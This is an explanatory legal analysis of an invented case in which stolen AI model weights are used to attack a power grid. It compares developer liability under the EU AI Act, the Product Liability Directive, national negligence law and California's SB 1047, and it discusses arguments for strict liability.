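The people who stole the weights and attacked the power grid in the invented case would be liable for the damage in any ordinary legal system. But investigators may never find them, and they probably could not pay $600 million, so the victims would seek compensation from the developer. In the EU, the Commission could fine the developer, and victims could bring separate claims against it. In California, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek both penalties and damages in one lawsuit.

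### Fines and market restrictions under the AI Act

Under *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to show that anyone suffered harm or that a theft took place, so it could fine a provider for leaving its weights badly protected. Article 101 does not give victims a share of the fine.

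The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also consider any commitments the provider made in a code of practice, though the article does not specify how. A signatory that kept its commitments could presumably expect a lower fine. The provider has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

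The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets a five-year time limit on fines, starting when the infringement ends. This could matter for thefts that go unnoticed for years. If a provider fixed its security in March 2027 and the Commission first learned in 2033 that someone had copied the weights before the fix, it would be too late to fine the provider. A request for information restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten.

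The Commission can also ask a provider to change its conduct, and a provider that refuses risks a fine for that alone. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of request:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about one
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

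The first item omits Article 55, which contains the security duty, so the Commission would probably have to evaluate the model before it could demand better protection for weights. The implementing regulation makes this easier by allowing evaluators access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding of infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

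These powers would do little about a copy that has already been stolen. A recall would take the model away from customers while the thief's copy kept running. The powers are more useful for making a provider fix its security before someone steals the next model. If the stolen model was unreleased, the provider could rely on the research exemption. Constantin reported that lawyers have raised this exemption in the AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic.

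### Claims for damages in the EU

The AI Act gives victims no claim for damages. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it would have created a presumption of causality, which the defendant could rebut, and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. As drafted, the disclosure power might not have covered the security records of a company that only supplied a general-purpose model. A study for the Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI.

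The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October, so victims have to use more general laws.

The main EU-wide liability law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December), and older products remain under a 1985 directive. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

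The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* reads "software" as including any AI. But recital 13 of the directive excludes mere information, such as e-books and source code. A provider might argue that a file of weights is only a list of numbers. That argument seems weak once someone runs the model, because the recital says software can cause damage "through its execution".

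The victims would find it harder to show that the model was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A cybersecurity vulnerability can therefore be a defect, as when a hacker can take over a car's brakes. But in the invented case, the weakness was in the developer's storage, and the model was no more dangerous to its customers after the theft than before. The victims could cite Article 55 as a mandatory safety requirement that the developer had breached. The developer would answer that Article 55 regulates how a company guards its model, not how safe the product is.

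If the victims did prove a relevant defect, the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the attackers. Article 13 of the directive rules this out where a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a product's cybersecurity vulnerability.

Article 11 of the European Union's directive is the biggest obstacle for people harmed by a stolen unreleased model. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Recital 49 describes almost exactly what happens in a theft, where someone else "caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against their will". In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice of the European Communities had already interpreted the equivalent defence in the 1985 directive as intended primarily for such cases. A claim over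 a model stolen before launch would therefore almost certainly fail.

The developer in the invented case had already launched its model, so its defence is less secure. It could argue that the copy taken from storage was never on the market, just as a car stolen from a factory was never on sale. The victims could reply that every copy of a model is the same product. *Veedfald* gives them some support. There, a Danish public authority made a fluid for flushing donated kidneys and used it in its own hospitals, where a defective batch made a kidney unusable. The Court held that the authority had put the fluid into circulation even though the fluid never left the hospitals. By the same reasoning, a provider could hardly claim that a model is not on the market because its weights stay on its own servers. But the Court relied on patients having to come to the hospital to receive the product, whereas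 the grid operator never used the developer's service.

The developer would have another defence if the attackers had removed the model's safeguards. A manufacturer is not liable for a defect that probably arose after the product went on the market, unless the change was within its control. Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer, so victims might be able to sue a criminal who sold the altered copy, if they could identify the seller.

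Even a successful claim would leave most of the loss uncompensated. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes property used solely for professional purposes. A patient injured in the blackout or a household whose appliances were ruined could seek compensation, but the grid operator could not recover the cost of its damaged equipment.

The operator would have to sue under national negligence law, which the directive leaves intact and which varies between member states. The operator would generally need to prove that the developer owed it a duty, was careless and thereby caused the damage. German law also allows damages for breach of a rule meant to protect others. The operator could try to rely on Article 55, but a court would first have to decide whether it is that kind of rule. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* argues that national laws and the new directive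 together are still insufficient, and calls for a single set of European liability rules.

### What California could have sought

Section 22606 of SB 1047 would have allowed only the Attorney General to sue a developer for breaching its safety and security duties. Victims could still have brought negligence claims, because the bill expressly preserved other laws.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to prove a violation, and theft of the weights alone would not have been enough. For a civil penalty, the violation would also have had to cause death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or pose an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one.

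thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, described these as fines for "post-harm" violations, which is a fair summary of most cases. But the words "theft or misappropriation of property" might have allowed a penalty sooner. If poor security led to the theft of the developer's own weights, the state could have argued that the violation had caused a theft of property, even if nobody had yet used the copy. The bill did not say whether the property had to belong to someone else.

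The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages, legal costs and injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). Penalties would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document defending the bill, described damages as a way to redress the harm, but the bill did not explain how any damages would reach the victims. Developers could not have used contracts to shift their liability to customers.

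In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

None of these factors would have been conclusive. Strictly, they applied only to duties of "reasonable care", while the cybersecurity duty required "reasonable" protections. A court would probably have used the same factors for both, since a developer's protocol also had to cover its security.

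### Whether SB 1047 covered stolen copies

No court ever interpreted SB 1047, so it is uncertain how the bill would have applied to a stolen copy. The cybersecurity duty, like the shutdown duty, did not cover copies outside the developer's control. The developer could still have been liable for the security failure that let the thief make the copy, because it controlled the original weights at the time.

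Other duties had no such limit. Section 22603(b)(3) required reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent a covered model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, whoever controlled them. The state might have argued that a careful developer would plan for a thief trying to remove the model's safeguards. But the developer had to meet this duty only before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. If a thief took the weights while the developer was still testing them, the state would have had to rely on section 22603(a)(8), which applied from before training began and required reasonable care to take other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks from the model and its derivatives.

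The definition of critical harm also suggests that the drafters had stolen weights in mind. It covered harm only if the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled it. Storage would be an odd word to include if harm from stolen weights could never count. The *Section-By-Section Summary* explained that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's activities. That test has little to do with fault. Almost any harm that depends on a stolen model would count, however well the developer guarded the weights, because there would have been nothing to steal if the developer had not created the model.

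A copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less is a harder case, because it seems to fall outside the literal definition of a derivative. The *Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, but a court would have relied more on the bill's wording. The state could also have argued that the altered copy was still a covered model, since its weights came from a training run above both thresholds. The developer would have replied that this reading made the category of derivatives largely pointless.

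This gap might have mattered less than it first appears. The duties about critical harm depended on whether a covered model or a derivative caused it, but the penalty provision did not mention critical harm. If the state could prove that careless security had allowed the theft and that the theft had led to property damage, it could have sought a penalty without deciding whether the stolen copy counted as a covered model or a derivative.

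### The sums in the invented case

Suppose SB 1047 had become law and the Attorney General proved that the developer's careless security had led to the grid attack. The model cost $200 million to train. Assuming that computing power accounted for the whole amount, the maximum penalties would have been as follows, alongside the EU's maximum for two possible sizes of company:

| Law and situation | Calculation | Maximum |
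|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation | 10% of $200 million | $20 million |
| SB 1047, later violation | 30% of $200 million | $60 million |
| AI Act, turnover of EUR 10 billion | 3% of turnover | EUR 300 million |
| AI Act, turnover of EUR 300 million | 3% is EUR 9 million, so the fixed amount applies | EUR 15 million |

The European maximum is EUR 15 million for any provider with turnover below EUR 500 million. Above that, it rises with turnover, while California's would have depended only on the cost of the computing power. A large company with many products could therefore face a far higher maximum in the EU. For the smaller company in the table, the two maximums are fairly close.

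Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $20 million, a thirtieth of the $600 million of damage. But the Attorney General could also have sought damages, which might have covered much or all of the loss. The bill left open whether several breaches behind one theft would count as a first violation and later ones. In the EU, the Commission can impose only the fine, and the grid operator has to bring its own claim under national law.

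### Should a developer pay if it was not careless?

Both laws make the developer's penalty depend on fault. Some scholars think that is too lenient for very dangerous technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for strict liability, under which a developer would pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. US courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives.

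Weil favors strict liability partly because courts in negligence cases tend to ask whether the developer should have added a particular safeguard, and seldom whether it should have built the system at all. If a model remains dangerous after every reasonable precaution, the public bears the remaining risk. Strict liability would shift that risk to the developer, which knows most about the model and decides whether to train it. Weil also proposed compulsory insurance, since a catastrophe could easily bankrupt the company responsible.

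Under this argument, a developer would have to pay for harm done with stolen weights even if it had excellent security and the thief was a foreign intelligence service. The developer would then have a reason to do more than is standard in the industry, such as keeping fewer copies or deleting a dangerous model it no longer needed. CEPA takes a similar view of AI harms in general, arguing that the companies that create the risk should bear its cost.

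A developer could object that it is also a victim of the theft, and that criminals chose to attack the grid. The objection is serious where even the best available security would have failed, because the threat of liability cannot produce protections that do not yet exist. It is less persuasive where the developer could have avoided the risk by not keeping the weights. The grid operator is a victim too, and it had no say in how the developer stored the weights. But strict liability might favour the largest companies, which can absorb a huge claim or afford the insurance.

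SB 1047 did not impose strict liability. The *Section-By-Section Summary* noted that developers "already have liability for failing to take reasonable care" under ordinary tort law, and said the bill would make that duty clearer. On this view, a developer would have been liable for its own carelessness even if a criminal's act completed the harm. thezvi likewise thought transparency was the bill's main addition to existing law.

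Outsiders usually know little about a company's security, a weakness of negligence law that the published protocols and yearly audits would have addressed. They would have helped less if every leading developer had similar, inadequate protections, because comparing the defendant with other developers would then have favoured the defendant. A court could still have found the whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them.
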